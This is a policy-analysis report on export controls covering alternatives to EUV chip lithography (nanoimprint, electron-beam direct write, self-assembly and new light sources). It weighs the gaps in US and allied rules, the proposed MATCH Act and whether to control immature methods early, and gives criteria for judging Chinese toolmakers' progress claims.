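The thresholds for electron-beam machines are loose enough to cover almost any modern tool. NuFlare's newest mask writer places features to within 1.1 nm, well within the 17 nm threshold. Multibeam's MBX resolves only about 30 nm, but a machine that could align cuts to SMIC's wiring would easily meet the 27 nm overlay test. The controls also cover electron sources and lens arrays specially designed for such machines.

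However, the direct-write entry requires a focused electron beam that the machine deflects. The SLAC team and the Peking University group flood a mask with electrons instead, so their approach falls under 3B991. This is odd, because projection could be much faster than direct write. Lace uses helium atoms, which are not light, X-rays, electrons or ions, and no lithography entry mentions them.

### Templates, resists and polymers

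The gaps are wider for the materials and accessories that each method needs. The list covers imprint templates only if they are for chips in another entry, 3A001. AI processors have their own entry, 3A090, so a template for one would not be covered unless the chip also met the tests in 3A001. The controls on EUV masks are much stricter. If a mask for an EUV chip falls outside the equivalent 3A001 entry, a second entry covers it.

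The resist entries also omit some of the most useful products. They cover resists for EUV and for imprint tools that print features of 45 nm or smaller, but they cover electron-beam resists only if the required dose is 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre (1 µC/cm²) or less. At that dose, a 16 nm square would receive about 16 electrons, and the number would typically vary by 25%. The earlier examples used 20 to 100 µC/cm² to avoid such errors, so the entry would not cover a resist suitable for fine direct writing. The list alone also does not require a licence to export resists for 193 nm light to China.

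No entry in the control list's section on chipmaking materials names the polymers used for self-assembly. The coating tools are also mostly uncontrolled, because 3B001 covers coating and baking equipment only for EUV resist. Self-assembly is therefore the least controlled of the main alternatives, although a chipmaker would still need a scanner to print the guide pattern.

### Measurement and design software

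The controls on supporting tools cover multipatterning much better than nanoimprint. Code 3B993 covers machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on 300 mm wafers, if they also have one of several features, such as a light source below 400 nm or more than one electron beam. It covers overlay measurement tools accurate to 0.5 nm or better that either connect to a track or can switch wavelengths in less than 25 milliseconds. It also covers stand-alone machines that measure a wafer's shape to improve the overlay of an immersion or EUV scanner.

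The Bureau explained that overlay matters because multipatterning lets older scanners make advanced chips. For the same reason, it added controls on design software for multipatterning and on computational lithography software, which corrects mask patterns. An earlier control on computational lithography covered only EUV masks.

The main inspection bottleneck for nanoimprint is the template, but the strict entry for mask inspection covers only EUV masks and blanks. Inspecting the printed wafers instead would require tools that 3B993 covers.

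### How US law reaches machines made abroad

Canon, IMS and NuFlare are foreign companies, but the US foreign direct product rule applies to some machines made abroad. It can cover a machine if the maker used certain US technology or software, or if the machine contains a part from a factory that relies on equipment developed with that technology or software. Nearly all chip factories use such equipment, so the Bureau tells exporters to treat even a single chip inside a listed machine as a warning sign that the rule applies.

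In December 2024 the Bureau created two versions of this rule for chipmaking equipment. One applies to sales to any buyer in China, but covers only the most sensitive machines. These include EUV scanners and imprint tools with overlay better than 1.5 nm, but not mask writers or direct-write machines. The other applies only to sales that involve the marked companies and covers a much longer list of equipment, including electron-beam tools and 3B993 machines.

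Both versions largely exempt exports from a group of allied countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. The next table shows how the rules apply to an imprint tool like Canon's if it contains at least one chip of the relevant kind and less than 25% US content.

| Route to China | Overlay of 2.4 nm | Overlay of 1.0 nm |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | US licence for any buyer | US licence for any buyer |
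| From Japan, sold by Canon | No US licence | No US licence |
| From Malaysia, sold by a local reseller | US licence if a marked company is involved | US licence for any buyer |

The tool that Canon shipped to the Texas Institute for Electronics therefore could not go on to China without a US licence. The Japanese government would decide whether an identical tool could go from Japan to China.

### Wassenaar, Japan and the Netherlands

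The older US entries for imprint tools, mask writers, direct-write machines and templates follow the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common export controls. Japan and the Netherlands are members and apply nearly the same entries, the Netherlands through a common EU list. A Canon tool that prints 14 nm lines should therefore need a Japanese licence for export to China, even without the US overlay tiers.

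Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member, so governments that wanted tighter rules on chipmaking equipment added their own. Japan's 23 additions in 2023 focused mostly on light-based lithography and on deposition, etching and cleaning equipment. The Dutch additions covered immersion scanners and several kinds of deposition equipment, and later some measurement and inspection tools. Neither country is publicly known to have copied the US overlay tiers for imprint. This makes little difference for now because the 45 nm entry already covers any imprint tool that could print leading-edge wiring. But none of the three lists is known to include self-assembly polymers or atom beams.

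SemiAnalysis has claimed that Japan's rules do not restrict re-export, which seems right as a description of the law. Japan licenses goods when they leave the country but, unlike the United States, does not claim general power over later sales abroad. Japan can still ask a buyer to promise not to resell a tool without permission, and a machine this complex would be hard to run without Canon's help.

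US law closes only part of the gap. As the Malaysian example shows, the foreign direct product rule would not require a licence for a reseller to send today's Canon tool to a Chinese company that the Bureau has not marked. A new company might remain unmarked for some time, although the Bureau warns exporters to watch for new customers whose managers or orders overlap with those of a restricted company. If Canon improved the tool's overlay to 1.0 nm, the reseller would need a licence to send it to any Chinese buyer.

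### What the lists cannot reach

US law formally covers some sales inside China. The Bureau's rules apply to transfers within a country, so a Chinese toolmaker would appear to need a US licence to deliver a listed scanner containing such a chip to a marked chipmaker. Aishengna is unlikely to apply for one, and the US government has no practical way to stop a delivery within Shanghai.

The US can do more to restrict the parts. Exporters need a licence to send any listed item to China if they know that a Chinese company will use it to develop or make listed chipmaking equipment. The December 2024 rule extended this requirement to parts for 3B993 machines, a category that would include a Chinese imprint tool with an overlay of 4 nm. The requirement doesn't cover ordinary unlisted parts, parts that China makes itself, or parts it buys from countries whose exports US law doesn't reach.

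US rules also exempt technology that is already public, so a Chinese team can read Canon's papers on alignment or imec's on polymers without a licence. People are harder to control than machines. The US restricts what its citizens and residents may do for advanced Chinese chipmakers, but these rules don't bind a Dutch or Chinese engineer who leaves ASML for Shenzhen. Dutch law or a confidentiality agreement may still apply, but the engineer will keep the knowledge they gained at ASML.

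### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would remove much of the difference between the two codes. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, March 2026 draft) would have US officials ask allied governments to adopt two kinds of control. The first is a countrywide ban on covered equipment for China and a few other states. The second is a ban on supplying or servicing factories that make advanced chips or belong to certain companies, including Huawei, Hua Hong and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt.

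Allies would have 150 days from the law's enactment to comply. If any did not, the United States would have to impose the controls on their exports, directly or by restricting American components in their machines. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allies were taking concrete steps to comply. If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

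The draft covers all immersion scanners, whatever their overlay. It also covers everything in 3B001, 3B002 (which includes EUV mask inspection) and 3B993 unless officials decide otherwise. An imprint tool with an overlay of 2.4 nm would then face the same countrywide ban as one with 1.0 nm. This would close the Malaysian route and block direct sales from Japan.

Officials could also add equipment that is not on any list, such as an atom-beam machine, if they found that no country of concern made anything comparable in high volume. They could not add self-assembly polymers this way, because polymers are a material, not equipment. But the ban on supplying particular factories applies to any item that US law can cover, which could include polymers and templates. The controls would expire after five years.

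In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the 2027 defence bill. They were apparently the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law. According to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

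On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed adding the chip measures to the defense bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three export control bills, presumably the same measures, and reports that the full text could appear within days.

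The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Congress had not passed the final defence bill, and the version of the act attached to it may differ from the March draft. The Dutch government, which opposes the act, would have the most to lose from the 150-day deadline. If it refused to align its rules, Washington would have to claim control over ASML's exports. Washington would have some leverage because ASML's light sources come from its American subsidiary, Cymer.

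## Should controls be extended to methods that are still immature?

Export control lists already cover most of the machines that might replace EUV, but they leave out self-assembly polymers, atom beams, and many templates and resists. Governments could add these now, years before any of these methods is likely to print chips in volume. If they wait until a method works, the machines may ship before the rules are written.

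### The case for acting early

The Dutch government withheld EUV machines from China before any had been delivered, so Chinese chipmakers never had one to run or stockpile. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) opposes many US controls on chipmaking equipment but calls EUV "a prime example of the power of export controls".

Governments restricted immersion scanners only after Chinese factories had come to depend on them, and then only for certain models and buyers. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Gregory Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected Washington to tighten its rules every year. By July 2024, ASML's chief executive was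 telling investors that the chipmakers were struggling to absorb what they had bought.

If a tool has never shipped to China, there are also no local engineers trained to maintain it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire engineers in China, who could keep repairing the machines if the companies had to leave. According to Allen, foreign toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced processes with Chinese clients before October 2022. An immature tool needs even more of this joint work, so a Chinese factory that tested one could learn a lot from its maker.

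Only a few companies, such as Canon, DNP, IMS and NuFlare, would need licences. Early controls would also cost little in lost sales. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, reports that ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025. That gives the Dutch government a strong reason to resist new limits. Canon's imprint tool has no Chinese market of that size to lose. If Canon sold 15 systems a year at $15 million each, about a tenth of the price of an EUV scanner, and a fifth went to China, its Chinese sales would bring in only $45 million a year.

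### The case for waiting

Most new lithography methods fail, and experts are poor at predicting which ones will. A regulator who had followed the 1997 American task force would have controlled three failed methods before EUV. Rules that describe a result, such as a limit on wavelength, avoid some of this guesswork.

Controls can also hurt the companies that develop the technology. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared US suppliers of newly restricted Chinese customers with similar US firms. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5%, or $857 million in market value for the average firm, and the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries in the next three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. These were mostly established companies losing existing sales, so the figures don't apply directly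 to a lithography start-up. But a start-up may have only a few possible first customers, and it needs customers' wafers to find the faults in its tool.

If only the United States extends controls, some of the work may move abroad. Reinsch and colleagues heard of a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and advertising the fact. Allen found that the three largest US toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times what the United States exported there in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The ratio rose because the companies were shipping more from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

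US controls exempt published research, but they can still harm joint research. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?* that US firms with Chinese research partners filed significantly fewer patents after the US government put Chinese companies in their field on its Entity List. Self-assembly would be particularly vulnerable because much of its progress comes from openly published work in Belgium, the United States and China.

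Extending controls to immature methods can also strain relations with allies. The Netherlands and Japan both controlled items outside the Wassenaar list in 2023, so Benson and Linafelter go too far in saying that neither country can do this by itself. But each addition takes legal work and risks Chinese retaliation. ChinaTalk cites a dispute from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less trouble over chip tools, because talks have gone on for years and the allies' security isn't at stake. Still, pressing Japan over an unproven imprint tool could use up goodwill that Washington needs for a servicing ban on immersion scanners, which would affect Chinese output now.

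### Do controls make China innovate faster?

Critics also argue that controls give Chinese companies a protected market, which speeds up the innovation that Washington wants to slow. The cleanest test of this argument concerns a 2007 rule that restricted US exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and dropped 18 after public comments. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

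Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms raised their R&D spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods, though from a low base.

However, officials had dropped the 18 categories partly because they had less military value or were easy to buy elsewhere, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, they still found a rise in patents, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Beijing had also launched a plan for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology in 2006, a year before the rule. If its subsidies favoured the same industries, the study's estimate of the controls' effect would include some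 of the effect of the subsidies.

Studies of the Entity List found worse outcomes for the targeted firms. Cao and colleagues identified 182 listed Chinese firms and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with firms that had similar patent records. Listing cut patent applications by 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality. The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors. The data end before the October 2022 controls, and listed firms might also file fewer patents because they have become more secretive.

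*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimated that listing cut revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, with no significant effect on solvency. The study had enough data for only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms. It also couldn't determine whether firms moved work into new companies, so some of the apparent losses may be relocation.

The evidence is mixed on whether listing a firm raises its R&D spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (2024) found that listing raised R&D intensity by about 17% in the following year but had little or negative effect on innovation output. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either R&D spending or intensity. Intensity usually means R&D divided by sales, so it can rise just because sales fall. The 2024 study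 also identifies government subsidies as one channel for the increase, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of Beijing's response.

The studies' findings are more consistent on who benefits. In the 2007 case, the restricted firms' Chinese suppliers innovated more. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the listed firms' fields, and Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. In chipmaking, SMIC is the customer and the toolmakers are its suppliers, so controls on tools may hurt Chinese chipmakers while helping Chinese toolmakers.

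### What happened to Chinese toolmakers

CSIS published two opposing studies of those toolmakers in 2024. Reinsch and colleagues found that the share of chipmaking equipment that China produced at home rose from 21% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and that local companies won 47% of Chinese factories' tenders in the first eight months of 2023. They concluded that controls were driving Chinese factories to "design out" American tools. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two US toolmakers, paid for the study.

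Allen, whose study RAND funded, put the domestic share of equipment bought by customers in China at only 9.6% by value in 2023. Much of the gap between estimates probably comes from what each source counts. In September 2026, 이 reported in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* that Chinese tools made up about 23% of spending on new equipment but 35% of installed machines. Chinese tools tend to be cheaper, so counting machines gives them a larger share than counting spending does.

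Allen also collected data on R&D spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very fast both before and after the October 2022 controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. This is evidence against the claim that controls started the boom. But the data leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which matter most for lithography. Fear of controls can also have much the same effect as controls. The memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it.

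Sales figures are no better at separating the causes. Naura, China's broadest toolmaker, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. State money, stockpiling and a boom in factory building all contributed to this growth. It has since slowed to 15% for the first nine months of 2026 and only 1% for the third quarter, according to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026). Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that gross margins at China's listed toolmakers mostly failed to rise with revenue, so a protected market leaves them less money for research than one would expect from their sales.

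Technical difficulty seems to explain China's progress better than controls do. CSET found that China's share of world sales of wafer-polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, while its share of lithography sales barely changed between 2019 and 2024. Allen adds that China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any US controls.

The Cold War, which is also often cited, is weak evidence for either side. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Soviet engineers copied Western chips and computers, some of them obtained illegally, and their industry stayed years behind. Central planning and the lack of a large consumer market would have held it back even without the controls.

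Nearly all of this evidence concerns technology that the targets already used. A Chinese chipmaker that loses its usual etching tool has to buy from another supplier. Chinese factories do not now rely on imprint tools for logic, so a ban on those tools would send few new orders to Prinano, the Chinese imprint company. Early control should therefore stimulate domestic toolmakers less than late control does. It could still signal which methods Washington takes seriously, but that effect is probably small for a method Beijing already plans to develop, as it did with EUV. In 2015, four years before the Dutch refusal, an official roadmap called for a domestic EUV machine before 2030.

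### Comparing the options

Governments have several choices between a full ban and doing nothing.

| Option | Nanoimprint | Direct write | Self-assembly materials | New light sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Specify the overlay test; cover templates for AI processors | Add a limit on beam current | Hard to define, since chemists can vary the polymer | Limit power after the collector |
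| Components and know-how | Template writing and inspection | Electron sources, arrays of columns | Purification methods | Mirrors, high-power lasers |
| End-user ban | Still allows sales to makers of optical parts | Still allows sales to laboratories | Good fit: ordinary chemicals, few worrying buyers | Weak: a new company can buy |
| Licence with a review date | Good fit | Good fit for multi-column machines | Heavy burden for small shipments | Good fit for complete sources |
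| Investment screening | Useful for start-ups | Useful for start-ups | Useful for small suppliers | Useful for start-ups |
| Watching only | Too late, as tools are on sale | Enough for single-beam research tools | Enough while defects stay high | Enough for storage rings |

A performance threshold works best when it applies to whatever limits production. For direct write, that is beam current, which the US entry does not include. A limit of 0.1 µA would exempt most research tools but still cover an 18-column machine that delivered 0.45 µA. The limit would have to be that low because 13 such machines could make the cuts on one layer. For EUV sources, a limit of 100 W would be far too high, since 15 W could be useful in a scanner with good optics.

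Controls on components matter most once China builds its own machines. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that problems with component deliveries could delay the toolmakers' record orders, and Naura has warned investors of similar shortages. Neither Li nor Naura attributes the problems to export controls, and the worldwide equipment boom may be the cause, but they show that parts can limit output. However, many lasers, pumps and sensors have ordinary uses, so a broad ban would also restrict harmless trade.

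End-user bans allow that trade but are easy to evade. Reinsch and colleagues note that the same etching tool can help make many generations of chips and that a customer can lie about which generation it makes.

A licence requirement with a review date suits methods whose future is uncertain. Officials can relax a rule quickly, but if they announce that they will tighten one, buyers rush to stock up. That is a reason to start with a licence requirement and let it lapse after, say, two years unless officials can show that the method is still advancing. The review could follow the model of the 2007 rule, for which officials judged each item by its military use, the size of US exports and whether other countries sold it.

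Investment screening is the cheapest way to protect a start-up's technology, because it blocks few sales. A Chinese state investor bought Mattson Technology, an American toolmaker, in 2016. CSET now ranks Mattson as the leading supplier of tools for stripping resist with gas, and its sales helped China tie with Japan for first place in that market. Rosnano's investment in Mapper moved know-how to Moscow. Blocking such deals deprives a start-up of capital, so governments may have to replace it with public money.

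### Which option fits which stage

Governments should screen investments in methods that are still in the laboratory, such as those using storage rings or helium atoms, but otherwise only monitor them. They should do the same for self-assembling polymers, which Chinese laboratories already study and which still produce far too many defects for large processors. Meanwhile, end-user bans can cover known chipmakers. Waiting is safe only if officials agree beforehand on what would trigger a licence requirement, such as a tenfold drop in defects in polymer patterns formed on guides printed with immersion scanners.

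Monitoring is no longer enough once a company offers a full-size machine, because a single sale can transfer a working design. Canon's imprint tool and Multibeam's direct-write machines are at this stage. Exporting them already requires a licence in many cases, and the most useful changes to the existing controls would be to add review dates, improve the thresholds and close the gaps in coverage of templates. The case for countrywide controls on sales, servicing and spare parts becomes much stronger when factories start to rely on a tool in production.

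Analysts disagree most about that last step. Allen argues that "half measures" bring nearly all the drawbacks of controls and few of the benefits. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* says the existing equipment controls have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. Benson and Linafelter would rather keep China dependent on Western machines, since each lost sale reduces future leverage. Reinsch and colleagues would keep strict controls only on highly specialised technology that China can't buy elsewhere or develop quickly.

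The two sides disagree less about immature lithography than about etching or deposition. Reinsch and colleagues propose a test under which an accurate imprint tool for logic chips and a multi-column electron-beam machine would probably qualify for control, because no Chinese company is known to make an equivalent of either. Self-assembly polymers probably would not qualify. Under the same test, blocking finished immersion scanners would lose much of its benefit once China can build good ones in quantity. Only controls on parts and know-how could then still slow China's production of them.

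## How can analysts tell real progress from announcements?

Controls that tighten in stages work only if officials notice when a method reaches the next stage. Most news about these methods comes from their developers, who choose which figures to publish. Analysts can judge a claim better by asking what kind of evidence supports it.

### A ladder of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

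| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single fine line | The tool can form a feature that narrow | Dense patterns, holes, line ends, speed |
| A full field, 26 by 33 mm | The pattern holds over the area of a large processor | Whether it lands in the right place on a real wafer |
| Overlay on an existing layer | The tool can add a layer to a half-built chip | Whether the finished layer works electrically |
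| A working circuit | Printing, etching and alignment have worked together at least once | How many attempts failed |
| Repeated wafers with defect counts | The likely yield for a chip of any size | Whether a customer's factory would get the same result |
| A customer's repeat order | A buyer who has run the tool wants more | What the buyer makes with it, and who pays |
| A product that outsiders can buy and take apart | The whole process works well enough to sell chips | Yield, cost, and which machines made it |

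Each result is evidence only about the kind of chip involved. According to 快科技's *100%自主可控！国产350nm光刻机拿下批量订单* (2026), a leading Chinese maker of compound semiconductors placed a repeat order for a batch of AST6200 machines nine months after the first one shipped. The machines are made by AMIES Technology, a spin-off from the scanner maker SMEE. The repeat order is good evidence that they work in a factory. But the machine resolves features only down to 350 nm, and its overlay of 80 nm is ten times the tolerance for cuts in SMIC's finest wiring, so the order is not evidence of progress toward advanced processors.

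Repeat orders are also weaker evidence in China than elsewhere. Beijing reportedly approves new factories only when half of their equipment is domestic, so a chipmaker may reorder a mediocre tool to get its expansion approved.

### Why line width says so little

Developers most often announce the narrowest line their tool can make, but research machines have long made very narrow lines. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists lines of 8 nm or less for an imported machine, and National Taiwan University's *E-beam Lithography* gives 8 nm for a Japanese one. The German toolmaker Raith sells a system that resolves less than 5 nm, according to LaPedus. Yet the Shanghai machine's overlay, or alignment between layers, is ±12 nm, so a feature it draws could easily miss a wire at SMIC's tightest pitch.

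A single line also takes very little time to write. With a beam of 1 nA and a dose of 100 µC/cm², a machine can draw a line 8 nm wide and 1 mm long in 8 milliseconds. The same machine would need more than a year to write the layer in the earlier example, which covers half a wafer.

Even an array of narrow lines may be a smaller advance than it sounds. A chipmaker can print lines at a 76 nm pitch, the distance from the center of one line to the center of the next, and then etch their sides until each is 15 nm wide. The pitch is still 76 nm, so the chip is no denser.

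An announcement is informative only if developers whose methods work are much more likely to make it than developers whose methods don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst gives a new method a 10% chance of reaching production. If 90% of successful developers and 80% of unsuccessful ones announce at some point that they have printed a very fine line, that news raises the chance to only 11%. If 50% of successful developers and 5% of unsuccessful ones win a repeat order, a repeat order raises the chance from 10% to 53%.

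### The numbers to ask for

A few numbers for each method are more useful. The last column uses the thresholds from the earlier calculations for large processors.

| Method | Number | Latest public figure | Level that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | Wafers per template | 50 (Koch and Patel) to 2,000 (Resnick) | 500, with at most 0.01 added defects per cm² |
| Nanoimprint | Overlay | 2.4 nm on average, 6.3 nm at the worst point | A similar average without the outliers |
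| Direct write | Total beam current | About 17 µA (Mapper, 2015) | 10 µA for cuts, 100 µA for whole layers |
| Direct write | Wafers per hour | 1 (Mapper, 2015) | About 10 |
| Self-assembly | Defects per cm² | About 10 | About 0.01, on a guide printed by immersion |
| Self-assembly | Placement error | 3.2 nm for holes, before the scanner's own error | Under 4.5 nm in total at a 36 nm pitch |
| Light source | EUV power after the collector | 600 W (ASML); at most 15 W (Langdao) | 15 W with good optics, 100 W for comfort |
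| Light source | Uptime | Over 100 hours in one run (Langdao) | About 7,000 hours a year |

All the numbers for a method should come from the same wafers or the same run, because a developer can improve overlay by working more slowly, or extend a template's life by accepting more defects. Throughput figures also mean little without the exposure dose.

### Prinano's two machines

News reports about Prinano, also known as Pulin, often confuse two different machines. In August 2025 the company delivered its PL-SR, which imprints one field at a time as Canon's tool does, to a Chinese maker of speciality chips. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) repeats a claim that the PL-SR can print lines narrower than 10 nm, compared with 14 nm for Canon's tool.

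Prinano also claimed that the resist film left beneath the pattern was under 10 nm thick and varied by less than 2 nm. If true, that is good enough for advanced chips. Alignment looks much worse. A DIGITIMES article reposted on SemiWiki says the company aimed to bring alignment error below 10 nm, which suggests it was still above that, whereas Canon's average is 2.4 nm. *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (van Gerven, 2025) also treats overlay and throughput as open questions.

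The June 2026 news concerned the PL-AS, a machine that uses air pressure to press a template onto a whole wafer at once. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports that Prinano and Shenzhen Litra Technology used the machine to validate mass production of photonic chips on 8-inch wafers, at a claimed tenth of the cost of DUV. Photonic chips, which guide light, suit nanoimprint because they need few aligned layers. Canon's actuators and laser correct the alignment of each field separately, which a whole-wafer press can't do. Success with the PL-AS is therefore very weak evidence about the PL-SR or logic chips.

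Even the photonic result is hard to place on the ladder. 虎嗅网 describes a customer who paid for a machine and took delivery, but Liu describes only a joint validation. 快科技's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线！国产真空气压式晶圆级纳米压印光刻机成本降至DUV 1/10* (2026) notes that Prinano disclosed no yields, shipments, orders or independent test data. Prinano has probably made working photonic devices and perhaps sold a tool for making them, but it has publicly shown little for advanced logic beyond a claimed line width.

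### Zhejiang University's electron-beam machine

Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) reports 8 nm lines and 0.6 nm precision for the university's Xizhi machine. Three days later, Hangzhou Municipal Government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025) added that the developers were discussing sales with HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary. Neither article gives the machine's beam current, wafers per hour or overlay.

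The 0.6 nm figure is unlikely to be overlay, because that would be better than the 0.9 nm of a recent ASML EUV scanner. It may be the smallest change in stage position that the machine can measure. Electron-beam tools commonly measure stage position with a 633 nm laser and divide each wavelength into 1,024 steps, which gives 0.62 nm. A machine can measure in steps that small and still misplace a pattern by several nanometres.

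If Xizhi could deliver 100 nA, a hundred times the current in the earlier laboratory example, it would still need about four days to write the example layer on one wafer. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* similarly concludes that the machine is a real step forward for Chinese research but no rival to ASML.

According to CSIS, such a machine gets so much publicity because local governments, universities and companies compete for recognition and money from Beijing, which gives them good reason to exaggerate. Claims can also become stronger as others repeat them. The Hangzhou reports describe Xizhi as entering its tests, but TrendForce refers to its "successful application testing".

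According to the SemiWiki article, Chinese toolmakers presented progress in several areas, including multi-beam lithography, at a 2025 symposium in Suzhou. The multi-beam work is less prominent but deserves more attention, since a beam current from one of those projects would be more informative than Xizhi's line width.

### Yuanjiwei's "5 nm-equivalent" chips

Yuanjiwei, a Shanghai start-up, wants to replace the silicon in transistors with "two-dimensional" materials, which are a few atoms thick. Transistors this thin leak less current when off, so engineers could make them smaller. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* that the company opened its pilot line in July 2026 and expects to make chips equivalent to 5 nm by 2029 without EUV.

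Yuanjiwei's chairman, Bao Wenzhong, co-led the Fudan University team that built WUJI, a processor made with molybdenum disulphide. It has 5,900 transistors, while the previous record for such materials was 115, according to China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025). WUJI is a working circuit, which puts Yuanjiwei's technology higher on the ladder than Xizhi. But one square millimetre of a chip made with SMIC's N+3 process holds about 19,000 times as many transistors as WUJI.

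Larger circuits also need far more reliable transistors. If one transistor in 8,500 failed at random, half the WUJI chips would still work. In a design with ten billion transistors and no spares, only one transistor in 14 billion could fail if half the chips were to work.

Yuanjiwei's schedule is very ambitious. TrendForce's *China’s Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (2026) reports that the company's line now offers version 0.1 of a design kit for 500 nm chips, and that the company wants a process comparable to 90 nm silicon by the end of 2026. Silicon chipmakers took about 16 years to get from 90 nm to 5 nm. Yuanjiwei plans to do the equivalent in three, though it can copy much of what they learned. It already seems to be behind, as *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (Zhou, 2026) reported in January that the line would begin full-scale production by June.

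"Equivalent" could refer to speed or power use instead of density. If it means density, the new material still requires fine printing. Tom's Hardware reports that imec, ASML and TSMC used EUV to make two-dimensional transistors at a 50 nm gate pitch, close to the 48 nm of a "5 nm" silicon chip. Without EUV, Yuanjiwei would probably need the same multipatterning as SMIC. It would also have to move up to 300 mm wafers, the size immersion scanners are built for. Analysts should ask for the gate and metal pitches and the number of working transistors on a typical chip, not the best one.

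### How SMIC surprised observers

SMIC began selling 7 nm-class chips without announcing them. In 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* identified SMIC's 7 nm-class process in a cryptocurrency-mining chip. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says SMIC was selling such chips by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier, so outsiders may have taken a year to notice them.

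People in the industry were less surprised. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, points out that news of a customer's design for the process had long been public. Experts then argued about the "7nm" label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that SMIC's gate pitch and second metal pitch matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and that SMIC's fins were further apart. Abt, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited".

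A year later, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a more complex SMIC chip. The launch surprised national security experts and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*. Shepardson's *US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023) reports that Raimondo told Congress there was no evidence China could make 7 nm chips at scale.

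Sales projections gave analysts a reason to take high-volume production seriously, although they did not prove it. CSIS reported projections that Huawei would sell about 40 million phones in 2023 and that roughly half would use the new chips. If each chip measured 1.37 cm² and 70% of them worked, as in Epoch AI's later example, making 20 million working chips would take about 60,000 wafers.

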